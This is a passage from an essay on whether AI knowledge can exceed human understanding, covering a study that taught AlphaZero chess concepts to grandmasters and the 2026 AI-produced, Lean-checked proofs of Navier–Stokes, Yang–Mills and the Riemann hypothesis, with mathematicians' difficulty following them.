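In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then planned to retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakened the king's defences enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster called the idea clever. This player had solved none of four puzzles about the concept before the lesson, and solved two of four new ones afterwards. Another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, was not taught successfully. One grandmaster found the right move for it before the lesson but chose a wrong one afterwards.

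The total rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, which suggests that the players learned something. But there was no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players might also have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do in general. On the other hand, they sometimes mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

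Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". This holds at most for the concepts they tested. They searched only for concepts with a simple form inside the network, then discarded those they could not teach to another program. If AlphaZero also contains concepts that no person could learn, this method would probably have missed them.

### Machine proofs in 2026

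Mathematics is a better place to look for a change of reach, because people can check that a result is correct before they understand it. In 2026, AI companies announced solutions to several of the best-known open problems. Many of these solutions came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

A small program called a kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the earlier steps and the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that kernels have been written in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the theorem they wanted to prove.

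By late November, outsiders had checked some of the results much more thoroughly than others:

| Result | Announced by | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts | OpenAI, September | Lean code runs, and mathematicians generally accept the result |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, October | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI approved the Lean statement |
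| Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, November | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
| The equations of fluid flow can break down without an outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | Nobody can check it fully until they release a data file |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI, October | OpenAI released the proofs for experts to study |

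The first result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper and the Lean code.

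Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared the paper with the code and found that they do not correspond, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. Someone who struggles with the paper may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the written version, which he has not published, runs to more than 250,000 pages. He says the method also proves a more general hypothesis, but the certificate from the Lean organisations covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge guided the work for about six weeks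 and that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. This account of their roles comes from an Anthropic employee, and a Lean check cannot confirm it.

The result surprised many people. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious early warning of dangerously advanced AI. An unexpectedly early proof is evidence of rapid progress, but its timing does not by itself show that the proof is beyond human understanding.

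### Whether mathematicians can follow the proofs

So far they have understood little. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's fluid-flow proof. The physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result said they "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof.

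Much of the difficulty may come from bad writing. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained to NPR that the fluid-flow paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought the paper could help the field if it were seriously rewritten.

The proofs also seem to use a lot of existing mathematics. Mint reports that the Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, thinks ten Balabans would have solved it by the 1990s. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know that much number theory, so an AI model has an advantage in breadth, but a specialist could perhaps learn each part.

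The length of a computer's proof does not show how hard its ideas are. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that a team he does not name cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines. If this is right, the original was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. At 50 lines a page, the shorter version would fill about 1,500 pages. Mathematicians have handled longer arguments by sharing the work. About 100 authors wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, which is more than 10,000 pages long.

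It is also too early to judge, because experts have had only weeks or months with the machine proofs of 2026. Grigori Perelman wrote his proof of the Poincaré conjecture for other mathematicians and posted it in 2002 and 2003, yet experts took until 2006 to write out the details.

### What would count as a change of reach

The clearest evidence of a level above human intelligence would be a result that people can verify but cannot learn to produce or explain, even after years of good teaching. Similarly, a chimpanzee can see that a key opens a box of food but cannot learn to design a lock.

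The machine would also need to understand the result better than we do. A proof that works through trillions of cases may contain no explanation, and in that case the machine that produced it would only have searched faster than we can. If it had found a real idea, it should be able to use it to solve new problems with much less searching.

Researchers could adapt Schut and colleagues' method by taking an idea from a machine that proves theorems and teaching it to a second machine with a limited set of examples. They would then teach the idea to mathematicians, who would get the same examples and as much time, notation and explanation as they wanted. If the second machine learned to solve new problems of that kind but the mathematicians never did, the idea might be beyond human reach.

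Repeated failure would still not prove that people can't learn the idea, since the pigeons learned to match with better training. Researchers would also need to explain why people must fail, for example by showing that using the idea requires relating twenty things at once and that breaking it into smaller steps would always take longer than a human life. Even then, people might learn it if their working memory were enlarged. The limit would then apply to present human brains, but not to every mind developed from one.
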